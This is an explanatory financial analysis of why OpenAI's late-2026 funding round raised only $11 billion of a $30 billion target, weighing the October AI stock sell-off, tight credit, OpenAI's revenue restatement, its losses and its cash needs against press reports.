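# Why OpenAI's November 2026 funding round was hard to close

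## The funding round and how such a round is closed

In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early November it had raised $11 billion, and it had lowered both the target and the valuation to get that far. Since the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI had previously had little trouble raising more than it aimed for, as Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. Press reports offered four explanations: investors had lost enthusiasm for AI spending in general; OpenAI's own finances put them off; its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was about to list on the stock market and drew the money away; or OpenAI asked too high a price.

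OpenAI had closed only part of the round by 6 November. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) described the $11 billion as "the initial part of a round". The date on which the first investors sign and pay, while the round stays open to others, is usually called the first close. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from 1 December that the company was still struggling to fill the rest of the round and had given investors more time to commit.

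### From pitch to payment

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to chosen investors on the same terms. The cash goes to the company, not to its existing shareholders. No exchange quotes a price for the shares, so the company and the investors have to agree on one.

A funding round normally begins with a pitch, in which the company tells possible investors how much money it wants, at roughly what price and for what purpose. In this case the investors seem to have moved first. *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a CNBC report that they came to OpenAI with proposals in September. OpenAI then presented the deal as a bridge to its IPO (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange). Dina (2026) was already describing it that way on 1 October, in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge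 round*.

Price talks come next, and early figures are rough. In mid-September the valuation under discussion was $1.2 trillion, according to Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*. Two weeks later it was $1.4 trillion, though Bloomberg's sources warned that the discussions were early and could change, according to The Straits Times (2026) in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*. Investors finally paid a price of $1.25 trillion, which was less than OpenAI had asked for but slightly above the first reported figure.

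Companies usually look for an anchor investor at this stage, a large early backer whose commitment is meant to encourage others. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that CNBC's sources named Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates as the leaders of the round.

Once a price has been proposed, investors make commitments, which are promises to put in a stated sum later. The sum can shrink until the investor signs. Some commitments did shrink in late October, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). The company turns commitments into allocations, the amount of the round that each investor gets. If the round is oversubscribed, the company rations it, and investors may receive less than they asked for. If demand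 falls short, each investor can have as much as it is willing to take, and the company looks for more buyers. OpenAI was in this second position by the end of October.

CNBC reported that on Thursday 22 October OpenAI told investors it wanted signatures by the end of the following week, while the final size of the round was still open. A deadline pushes undecided investors to decide, so this one was also a way for OpenAI to find out how big the round would be. But the deadline was not binding, and OpenAI could move it.

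At the first close, the investors sign, pay and receive their shares. According to *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had received the money by Friday 6 November, a week after the deadline, and expected the rest within weeks. The rest could be as much as $9 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites the same Bloomberg report.

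Later closes let other investors in, ordinarily at the same price. OpenAI planned to approach family offices, which manage the fortunes of single families, and wealthy individuals, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026). The plan included a retail offering, which here means a later sale of shares in the round to wealthy individuals through banks and advisers. Dina relates a Financial Times report that these individuals would invest at the same $1.25 trillion valuation.

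The plainest reason to close a round in parts is that investors who have committed can still change their minds before they pay. If a company waits for its last investor, the earlier ones have weeks to back out, and in a falling market some of them will. Closing early with whoever is ready secures their cash and gives later investors a price that somebody has actually paid. It also accommodates differences in paperwork, since a large fund with its own lawyers can move faster than a bank that has to offer shares to many separate clients. OpenAI also had uses for the cash, which Deutscher expected to help cover the company's heavy infrastructure bills until it listed. Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic went public, because the two companies draw on similar investors.

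One drawback of a first close is that once its size is public, investors who have not yet signed can see how many others held back. The price also becomes awkward to change, because investors who bought shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would object if the next group paid less.

OpenAI also built up its previous round in stages, so closing in parts is not in itself a sign of trouble. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reports that in late March the company was adding about $10 billion from venture investors, which would take that round past $120 billion, and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, confirmed the extra fundraising on CNBC. The late money in March was a top-up, whereas in November OpenAI needed it to reach a target that it had already cut by a third.

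### March to November 2026

The March round brought in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In June OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. A confidential filing lets a company begin the regulator's review before it publishes its accounts. A listing in 2026 looked possible, but in August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She also said that Anthropic might go public first, adding, "That's OK, we are running our own race" (CNBC, quoted in Tangermann 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*). In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public."

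With the IPO put off, any large sum of new money had to come from private investors or lenders in the meantime. Bloomberg linked the new round to the delay in its first report of the $30 billion target. The table gives the dates the news came out, and the decisions may have been made some days earlier.

| 2026 | What happened | Reported by | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion raised at $852 billion | Bloomberg | 凤凰网 |
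| 19 August | IPO put off to 2027 | CNBC | Tangermann |
| 29 September | At least $30 billion sought at about $1.4 trillion | Bloomberg | The Straits Times |
| 22 October | Valuation cut to $1.25 trillion | CNBC, Bloomberg | Dina |
| 30 October | Target cut to about $20 billion | Financial Times | Dina |
| 30 October | About $11 billion committed | Wall Street Journal | Коммерсантъ |
| 6 November | About $11 billion paid in at $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg | 凤凰网 |

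OpenAI lowered the valuation while it still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, and lowered the target only eight days later, on the day of the deadline. In the last two rows, the sum committed on 30 October and the sum paid in on 6 November are the same to the nearest billion, so there is no sign that investors backed out in between or that the extra week brought in much new money.

### What the money buys

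A valuation can be stated in two ways. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. New investors own their money's share of the post-money total:

share sold = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

For the deal OpenAI first sought, that is 30 ÷ (1,400 + 30), or 2.1% of the company. The same sum for the other terms gives:

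| Terms | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion at $1.4 trillion (first target) | $1,430 billion | 2.1% |
| $30 billion at $1.25 trillion (after the price cut) | $1,280 billion | 2.3% |
| $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (revised target) | $1,270 billion | 1.6% |
| $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (first close) | $1,261 billion | 0.9% |

These figures treat both valuations as pre-money. Bloomberg's sources gave the $1.4 trillion as "not including the money raised", and CNBC's sources described the $1.25 trillion the same way. Reuters did not state the basis when it reported the first close. The basis makes almost no difference, because $11 billion would still buy 0.9% and $20 billion 1.6% if the $1.25 trillion already included the new cash.

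Whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money matters much more for the comparison with March, because the $852 billion is a post-money figure. The Star's *OpenAI set to raise US$10bil from investors* (2026) gives the pre-money valuation as $730 billion, to which the round added $122 billion. Investors in that round took about 14% of the company. By comparison, the autumn round was a small sale even at its full intended size.

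The change in OpenAI's value between the two rounds is the difference between March's post-money valuation and November's pre-money valuation, because OpenAI already had March's cash when the autumn talks began. By that measure, its value rose about 47%, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion. Comparing the two pre-money valuations gives 71%, which overstates the rise by counting the $122 billion raised in March as growth. Someone who bought in March had a paper gain of somewhat under half by November, allowing for any shares OpenAI issued to staff in between. The asking price fell by $150 billion, or 11%, but this was not a down round, which is a round priced below the company's previous valuation.

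Selling $30 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion would have diluted existing shareholders by only about another quarter of a percentage point. The cash shortfall was a larger problem, at $19 billion below the first target and $9 billion below the second.

### Where the story comes from

Almost all of this rests on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, CNBC, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. OpenAI declined to comment on Bloomberg's reports in October and November. Friar's and Altman's remarks are better supported because they are attributed by name, as is the Financial Times' account of the price cut because it is based on documents the paper had seen. The $11 billion figure is also fairly well supported, since the Journal reported it as commitments, Bloomberg reported it as money received, and Reuters then got it from a source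 of its own. Outsiders can't tell whether the three newsrooms were talking to different people.

News reports differ on the valuation OpenAI first sought. Two investors told Reuters it was $1.5 trillion, which would make the eventual cut 17%. Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Journal all reported $1.4 trillion, so that is the safer figure, though OpenAI may have proposed different valuations to different investors. The reports also differ slightly on the amount to be raised. Bloomberg first reported "at least" $30 billion, while CNBC and Reuters later reported "up to" $30 billion.

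Much of the remaining coverage repeats the Journal's report. On 3 November the French technology site Clubic published an article by Guyot (2026), *Coup de froid pour OpenAI*, with the same figures of $11 billion in commitments out of $30 billion sought. It is best read as a repetition of the Journal's report rather than further confirmation. Retelling also introduces mistakes. Deutscher at one point gives the valuation as $1.25 billion. Tangermann, writing for the science and technology site Futurism, dates the Journal's report to Monday 2 November, but Коммерсантъ had already summarised it by 03:55 UTC on 31 October, late evening on the 30th in New York. The correct date puts the Journal's count on the day of OpenAI's own deadline, before the weekend.

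A harder problem is that people negotiating a deal have reasons to talk. An investor still bargaining gains from reports of weak demand, and anyone selling the deal from reports that it is nearly done. On 22 October CNBC's sources said OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion, but eight days later it had commitments for little more than a third of that.

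## The case that investors had turned against AI spending

On this account, OpenAI was mostly unlucky. It sought $30 billion in the month when investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off, and any company asking for that much would have struggled. The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal both reported something close to this on 30 October. The Financial Times' sources linked the reduced commitments to falling AI stocks. According to Коммерсантъ's summary, the Journal attributed the weak result to cooling interest in AI and greater investor caution, during a sell-off that followed poor results from Google, Amazon and Intel. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Wanted $30BN. It Got $11BN* (2026), a daily news briefing, also relays the Journal's broader claim that access to cheap money had become the new bottleneck in building AI. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that some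 lenders were running out of room for AI debt.

### The October sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, closed at a record on 6 October, one week after the first reports of a $1.4 trillion valuation for OpenAI. OpenAI had therefore set its price very near the top of the market.

AI stocks fell two days later. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the drop to news about the company's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, multiplied up to a full year. It is therefore hard to treat the sell-off as an outside event that OpenAI had no part in causing.

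Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell more than 15% on 14 October, according to 龙 in *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Investors were selling AI shares in particular. Goldman Sachs figures in the same article show AI data-centre shares down 7.9% over five days and semiconductor shares down 7.6%, while the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 0.17%.

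Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its results on the evening of 28 October. Its shares fell more than 12% the next day, their worst day since the company listed in 2004, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*. Amazon and Intel had also disappointed investors by the time markets opened on Friday 30 October, the day OpenAI's commitments were due. Intel fell almost 29% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%, leaving the index 7.8% below its record. Companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 had lost about $2 trillion in market value over the month, according to a Reuters estimate in trend.at's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026).

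About a third of the Composite's fall from its peak came on that last day. Based on the closing figures, the index was only about 5% below its record on Thursday evening. The Financial Times had the story of the reduced commitments by Friday, so at least some of the investors who pulled back were probably reacting to this smaller fall and to Alphabet's very bad Thursday.

### What alarmed investors in the results

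Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash. The difference, called free cash flow, was minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The second-quarter figure was the first negative one in the company's history. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, then told investors that capital spending would "increase significantly" in 2027.

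Demand for AI was strong. Revenue at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit roughly tripled. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) quotes David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, as saying, "The problem is everything else." Search advertising grew by 12%, slower than some analysts had expected, and a Google executive said that the company's AI search mode was earning less from advertising. Alphabet also missed the profit forecast by 89 cents a share. Losses on its investments in other companies account for only 55 cents of that, so the rest of the business also fell short.

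At Amazon, the worry was more plainly about cash. The company had burned through $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months, according to an Associated Press report in KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June*. In mid-October, 龙 had put the 12-month cash burn at only $7.6 billion. Amazon also reported spending $94.8 billion on property and equipment, mainly for AI, though the Associated Press does not state the period. Its shares were still down only 1.9% on Friday afternoon.

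Meta was in a similar position. It had just reported its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade, and on Friday the credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on the company from stable to negative. S&P expects Meta's cash deficit to reach $39 billion this year and $71 billion next year. Meta disputes the agency's view of how much it can earn from AI.

The fall in Intel's share price is poor evidence about returns on AI data centres. Intel's profit for the latest quarter beat expectations, but investors sold because its forecast for the next quarter fell short. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, blamed the weak forecast on continuing pressure on the personal-computer industry. The fall did add to the gloom on the day of OpenAI's deadline.

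The biggest cloud companies expect to invest $800 billion this year and more than $1 trillion next year, according to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026). Ma also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and that AI will bring them at most $3.6 trillion. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that AI investing was leaving "the hopes and dreams phase" and entering a "show me" phase.

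### A shortage of cheap money

Lenders had become wary well before the October results. On 5 October, 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* relayed reporting by The Information on high-yield bonds, which riskier borrowers issue. All four high-yield data-centre bonds sold since July had gone for less than face value, compared with three of the ten before them. Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had become choosier about data-centre loans. Société Générale already knew OpenAI's plans, having led a $7.1 billion loan for the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle.

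Fear among lenders was "sharpening noticeably" by the middle of October, according to *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026). CoreWeave bonds issued in April were trading below 80 cents on the dollar, so a buyer would earn more than 15% a year if the company paid in full. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that CoreWeave could no longer borrow at 9%, and that even that rate would destroy value with returns of 5%. Yields on even the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% by 19 November, according to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026). On 28 October, Bloomberg quoted the head of technology lending at a large European bank as saying that the bank was close to the limit of what it could lend to the sector.

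The figures on how much AI companies borrowed are less clear. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) shows AI debt issuance falling from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But a Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 blamed enormous bond sales by cloud and chip companies in September for pushing up long-term interest rates. The two sources may be counting different borrowers. The rise in borrowing costs is better evidence of a squeeze, because several sources report it for different kinds of debt.

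OpenAI was selling shares, so it did not have to pay these rates on the new money, but they still mattered to the buyers. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had passed 5.3%, and when safe investments pay more, investors demand a higher return from risky ones. OpenAI's value is especially sensitive to that required return because much of it lies in profits the company may earn many years from now. If an investor's required return rises from 10% to 11%, a dollar of profit ten years away falls in value from about 39 cents to 35 cents, a drop of 9%. This is general finance, and no outlet reported that an investor in the round made this calculation.

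OpenAI also faced more competition for investors' money. Listed American companies had raised about $430 billion this year by issuing additional shares, and 龙 reports that 45% of it went to AI companies. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, called the competition for capital the fiercest of his career. Meta had announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and a committee of its board argued for doing so "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market".

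### How falling share prices reach a private round

A bad day on the Nasdaq can affect a private funding round, even though it does not automatically change the price of OpenAI's unlisted shares.

Falling share prices affect a private company's valuation most directly through comparison. Investors judge what a private company is worth by looking at what the market pays for listed companies with similar prospects, often as a multiple of revenue. When those multiples fall, the private company's asking price looks higher even though it has not changed. If OpenAI's valuation had followed the Nasdaq Composite from its record to 30 October, it would have fallen from $1.4 trillion to about $1.29 trillion. OpenAI had already cut its price to $1.25 trillion by 22 October. The market's fall could account for much of that cut, although the market's two worst days came after it.

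A market fall can also stop large funds from investing because of their own rules. Pension funds and similar investors often limit the share of their money that they put into private companies. A $100 billion fund with a 20% limit and $19 billion already in private holdings can invest another $1 billion. If its other investments fall by 7.8%, the whole fund shrinks to $93.7 billion and the private holdings make up 20.3% of it, which is over the limit. The fund then has no room to invest in OpenAI, though it may like the company as much as before. Investors call this the denominator effect. It can lead a fund to refuse after a modest fall, but only if the fund was already near its limit.

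Investors could also wait. OpenAI had fixed the price at $1.25 trillion, so each further fall in listed AI shares made the round look more expensive by comparison. By Thursday evening, investors could buy Alphabet shares for 12% less than the day before and sell them whenever they liked. Those who still wanted OpenAI shares could hope for a lower price later in the round or at its IPO in 2027.

Press reports on the round describe AI shares falling and some investors reducing their commitments at the same time. The steps connecting the two are inferred from general finance. No report names a fund that reached its limit or an investor who recalculated OpenAI's value from listed companies. The Financial Times' sources did see a connection, which is some evidence for it, but investors with other doubts about the deal could also have used the falling market as a polite reason to back out.

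### Would a few bad weeks stop a long-term investor?

OpenAI's backers expected its technology to grow for decades, so one bad month should have mattered little to them. On the Friday afternoon of the deadline, the American stock market as a whole was only 3.4% below its all-time high, and nearly as many shares in the S&P 500 were rising as falling. Parekh expects the data centres to get built despite the financing squeeze, "just slower". Connor Minnaar, a bond portfolio manager at Manulife Investment Management quoted by 董, said that many companies were racing to bring capacity online and that the cost of finance was a secondary concern. Some investors in the round evidently took a long view as well. The Financial Times reported on deadline day that Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, three large American venture capital firms, still planned to invest.

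This argument would be stronger if OpenAI had sold the round as a long-term investment. Sources cited by Dina called it an "opportunistic" bridge to the IPO, and a round of that kind depends on favorable conditions lasting. Investors who buy shares a year before a listing have to care what the stock market will pay for them then, and October gave those investors good reason to lower their estimates.

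The size of the shortfall is harder to explain. Commitments came to about 37% of the original target, after the index fell less than 8%. Demand for a share sale need not shrink in proportion to the market, since an investor who loses confidence may buy nothing at all. But if falling prices were the main obstacle, one would expect investors to wait until prices recovered. By about 12 November, the Nasdaq 100 was only 0.3% above its closing level on 30 October, yet OpenAI had $15 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is about $4 billion more than at the round's first close.

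Other companies were raising large sums in the same weeks. SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft had raised $25 billion. On 2 November Oracle announced that it would seek $20 billion from shares and bonds, and Anthropic was going ahead with its IPO. The comparison is imperfect, because lenders have a claim on a company's cash before shareholders do, and Meta had only announced its share sale. Even so, some company could probably have raised $30 billion for AI that autumn. Analysts at Bank of America thought capital was still ample for companies with strong credit ratings and for projects that suppliers were willing to back. Ma suggests that Wall Street may have been growing more selective, financing strong companies and turning away weaker ones. If so, the sell-off made investors examine OpenAI more closely, and how much they invested depended on what they found in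 its accounts.

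## The case that OpenAI's own finances put investors off

An investor with access to OpenAI's accounts in October had several reasons to worry. Revenue had grown slowly in the spring, losses were running at more than $10 billion a quarter, the company expected to use far more cash by 2030 than it had raised, and its best-known revenue figure had just dropped by $20 billion. These problems were specific to OpenAI, so if they explain the shortfall, the round would have been hard to close even in a calm market.

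The most direct evidence is the Financial Times report of 1 December. According to Landymore's summary, investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how quickly it was burning cash. But the first investors had decided a month earlier, so it matters which figures they had by then.

### A slow spring and a fast summer

OpenAI justified its March valuation by pointing to its growth. Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026) quotes a blog post in which OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month and claimed to be growing four times as fast as the companies of the internet and mobile eras, including Alphabet and Meta.

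OpenAI's revenue for April to June was a disappointing $6.7 billion, about 18% more than in the first quarter, which implies roughly $5.7 billion for January to March. The Wall Street Journal reported the figure at the time, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The Journal repeated it in its 30 October story about the round, which Kommersant summarised. Growth of 18% a quarter would nearly double a company's revenue in a year, but it looked poor compared with OpenAI's own claims in March and with Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in the same quarter.

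Growth then picked up sharply. OpenAI told investors on 10 November that third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times the figure a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which first reported the results, describes a rebound "from a period of slower growth". Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), attributes the increase to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers.

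Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 5 November that most of the company's sales now come from businesses, which Landymore (2026) calls a boast in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The share was just over 40% in March, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources put businesses and consumers at about half each, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Either way, Brockman had an answer to the complaint that OpenAI depends on a chatbot most people use for free. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and in August its advertising was bringing in money at an annual rate of just $1 billion.

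Price cuts make OpenAI's growth harder to judge. By mid-August, prices for leading American models had fallen almost a quarter in a month, according to data firm Silicon Data, cited in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. After cutting prices by a quarter, a company has to sell a third more to earn the same revenue. OpenAI's sales volume grew by far more than that, but serving the extra use also costs money.

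In December, after a report that revenue had been flat since September, OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing", according to Fortune. That description is fair for the third quarter, at least.

### Two figures for one loss

Press reports put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss (the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue) at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The smaller figure is "adjusted" to leave out the shares and share options that OpenAI gives its staff. These cost $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them gives the $13.5 billion figure that the Financial Times used in December.

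| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Costs, without staff shares | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |
| Staff shares | not reported | $2.6 billion |
| Operating loss | not reported | $13.5 billion |

The costs in the second row are revenue plus the adjusted loss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives the loss per dollar of revenue, which fell by more than a quarter. That is real progress, but costs still rose by more than revenue did, $4.1 billion against $3.3 billion. This doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each sale, because an AI company's costs also include research and training for unreleased models.

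The larger loss is arguably the fairer measure for a new shareholder, because paying staff in shares shrinks everyone else's stake even though it uses no cash. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging how soon OpenAI will need money again.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion, with CNBC putting it at $68 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that, according to documents shared with investors, OpenAI's own figure for the end of September was close to $50 billion. The Financial Times described this as about $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

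The $20 billion gap between the two totals comes from different ways of counting what customers pay through partners, such as cloud providers that resell OpenAI's models, and not from lost sales. Gross revenue includes the customer's whole payment, while net revenue includes only the part that the AI company keeps.

Suppose that in one month customers pay an AI company $60 million directly. Other customers pay $40 million for its models through a cloud provider, which keeps $15 million and passes on $25 million. The company spends $50 million on running the models and everything else.

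| Invented example, one month | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $60 million | $60 million |
| Sales through the cloud provider | $40 million | $25 million |
| Revenue | $100 million | $85 million |
| Cloud provider's cut, counted as a cost | $15 million | none |
| Other costs | $50 million | $50 million |
| Profit | $35 million | $35 million |
| Annualized revenue | $1,200 million | $1,020 million |

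Profit and cash are the same in both columns. Annualizing multiplies the $15 million difference by twelve, to $180 million.

Anthropic counts such sales gross, while OpenAI counts some of them net. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. If the $70 billion and $50 billion figures cover the same month, OpenAI's partners were keeping about 29 cents of every dollar its customers spent.

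Counting revenue gross also makes a company's losses look smaller relative to its revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss was 109% of its net revenue in the third quarter. If revenue had been 40% higher and the loss the same, the figure would have been about 78%.

The lower figure holds up well against OpenAI's other numbers. In *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, 鲍 reports that the documents put annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July, or $2.5 billion a month. By the end of September it was close to $4.2 billion a month. If August fell halfway between, the three months add up to $10 billion, which matches the revenue OpenAI later reported for the quarter. Wheatley reports that the company also told investors its annualized revenue had grown 77% during the quarter, and 107% for business customers. 鲍 describes these as year-over-year increases, but the 77% can't be, since quarterly revenue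 had nearly tripled over the year.

OpenAI's growth over the summer may have looked better than it was for the same reason. In mid-August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on the company's annualized revenue, and Benzinga described $40 billion as roughly double the end-2025 level. The later documents give only $30 billion for the end of July. The ratio of $40 billion to $30 billion is close to that of $70 billion to $50 billion, so the August figure was probably gross as well. Benzinga had earlier put the end-2025 level at $21.4 billion, apparently a net figure. On that basis, annualized revenue had risen about 40% by the end of July rather than doubling.

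### Who produced the higher figure, and when investors saw the lower one

OpenAI's side reached the press through unnamed sources. Mills' sources said the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" revenue because investors wanted a like-for-like comparison with Anthropic. A source gave CNBC much the same explanation for its $68 billion figure, but in 鲍's account the investors did the conversion themselves. OpenAI declined to comment on the record.

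How much the revision should have hurt OpenAI depends on which version is right. Investors who asked for a gross figure, or calculated one, knew what it included and had no reason to feel misled by a later net figure, but those who had only read about $70 billion in the news might well have felt misled. The Financial Times' wording suggests that some did, though OpenAI may have explained the method to some investors and not others.

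The date of the correction is unclear. Landymore wrote in November that OpenAI gave the $50 billion figure in October, a month after telling investors the higher one, but wrote in December that OpenAI had admitted the lower figure to investors in September. The documents describe revenue at the end of September, so OpenAI could have given investors a forecast that month but hardly a final figure. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, dates the documents to 8 October, which may only be the day the Financial Times wrote about them. Wheatley places the $68 billion report two months before the correction, whereas Mills and Hürriyet Daily News place the higher figure in September.

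Investors had the lower figure by 8 October, two weeks before news of the price cut and three weeks before the deadline for signing. Everyone who joined at the first close therefore had the chance to learn that the $70 billion figure had been corrected. Some may have relied on the higher figure when they first discussed a valuation of $1.4 trillion in late September, and the correction gave them a reason to bargain or leave.

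Several of the figures that the press later used to explain the weak round came out too late to have caused it:

| Figure | Reported by | Before the first close on 6 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% | August | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of about $50 billion | 8 October | Yes |
| Forecast cash use of about $280 billion by 2030 | Early October | Yes |
| Businesses bring in most sales | 5 November | Yes, but after the signing deadline |
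| Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | 10 November | No |
| Third-quarter losses of $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion | From 10 November | No |

Investors in a private round often see more than the press does, and some may have had early third-quarter results. Investors could also have estimated the revenue from the October documents, but the loss would have been much harder to work out. An investor put off in October by OpenAI's losses was therefore probably looking at the second quarter, when the company lost $1.50 for each dollar it took in. The third-quarter results should have made the remaining shares somewhat easier to sell.

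### How long the money would last

OpenAI needs cash mostly to pay for computing. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power, according to Benzinga, which was less than some of its earlier plans. Converge Digest reports that in one deal OpenAI arranged for five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia systems, three for running models and two for training them. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

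Blake, citing the Financial Times, reports an internal forecast that OpenAI will use about $278 billion more cash than it brings in from 2026 through 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion of cash used in 2025. 鲍 reports a cumulative loss of about $280 billion, presumably the same forecast rounded. Blake's site is minor, but the close match makes the number more credible.

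A company's operating loss can differ from its cash use because it may pay for equipment years before the full cost appears in its losses, or collect money from customers in advance. OpenAI has not published its cash use for 2026, so the table gives two rough estimates, one based on the third-quarter adjusted loss and one on the five-year forecast.

| How long the money lasts | $11 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
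|---|---|---|---|
| At the third-quarter adjusted loss ($3.6 billion a month) | 3 months | 5½ months | 8 months |
| At the average forecast cash use ($4.6 billion a month) | 2½ months | 4 months | 6½ months |

The forecast is unlikely to be spread evenly over five years, so the second row could be far off for any particular month. Still, even the full $30 billion would have run out before the end of 2027 on either estimate if OpenAI had no other funds.

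OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and Pulse 2.0 reports that it also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion. Its adjusted losses over the next two quarters came to $21 billion. If investors had paid in all of the March money, about $100 billion would have been left at the end of September, before spending on equipment and other items that operating losses exclude. Around the start of October, according to 鲍, chief financial officer Sarah Friar described the company as well capitalised, which these figures broadly support.

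With that much cash, OpenAI could afford to delay its IPO and let Anthropic list first, a possibility that Friar had played down to staff in August. Sam Altman said in September that it was a bad time to go public, partly because of the continuing disputes over AI safety.

For a new investor, though, the long-term need was the bigger problem. Subtracting the March money from the five-year forecast leaves about $156 billion to raise by 2030, less whatever cash OpenAI held when the year began. A $30 billion autumn round would have covered about a fifth of that, and an $11 billion round only 7%. OpenAI would have to get the rest from lenders, an IPO or more private investors. Each further sale of shares would shrink the stake of anyone who bought in the autumn, and a sale at a lower price would shrink it more.

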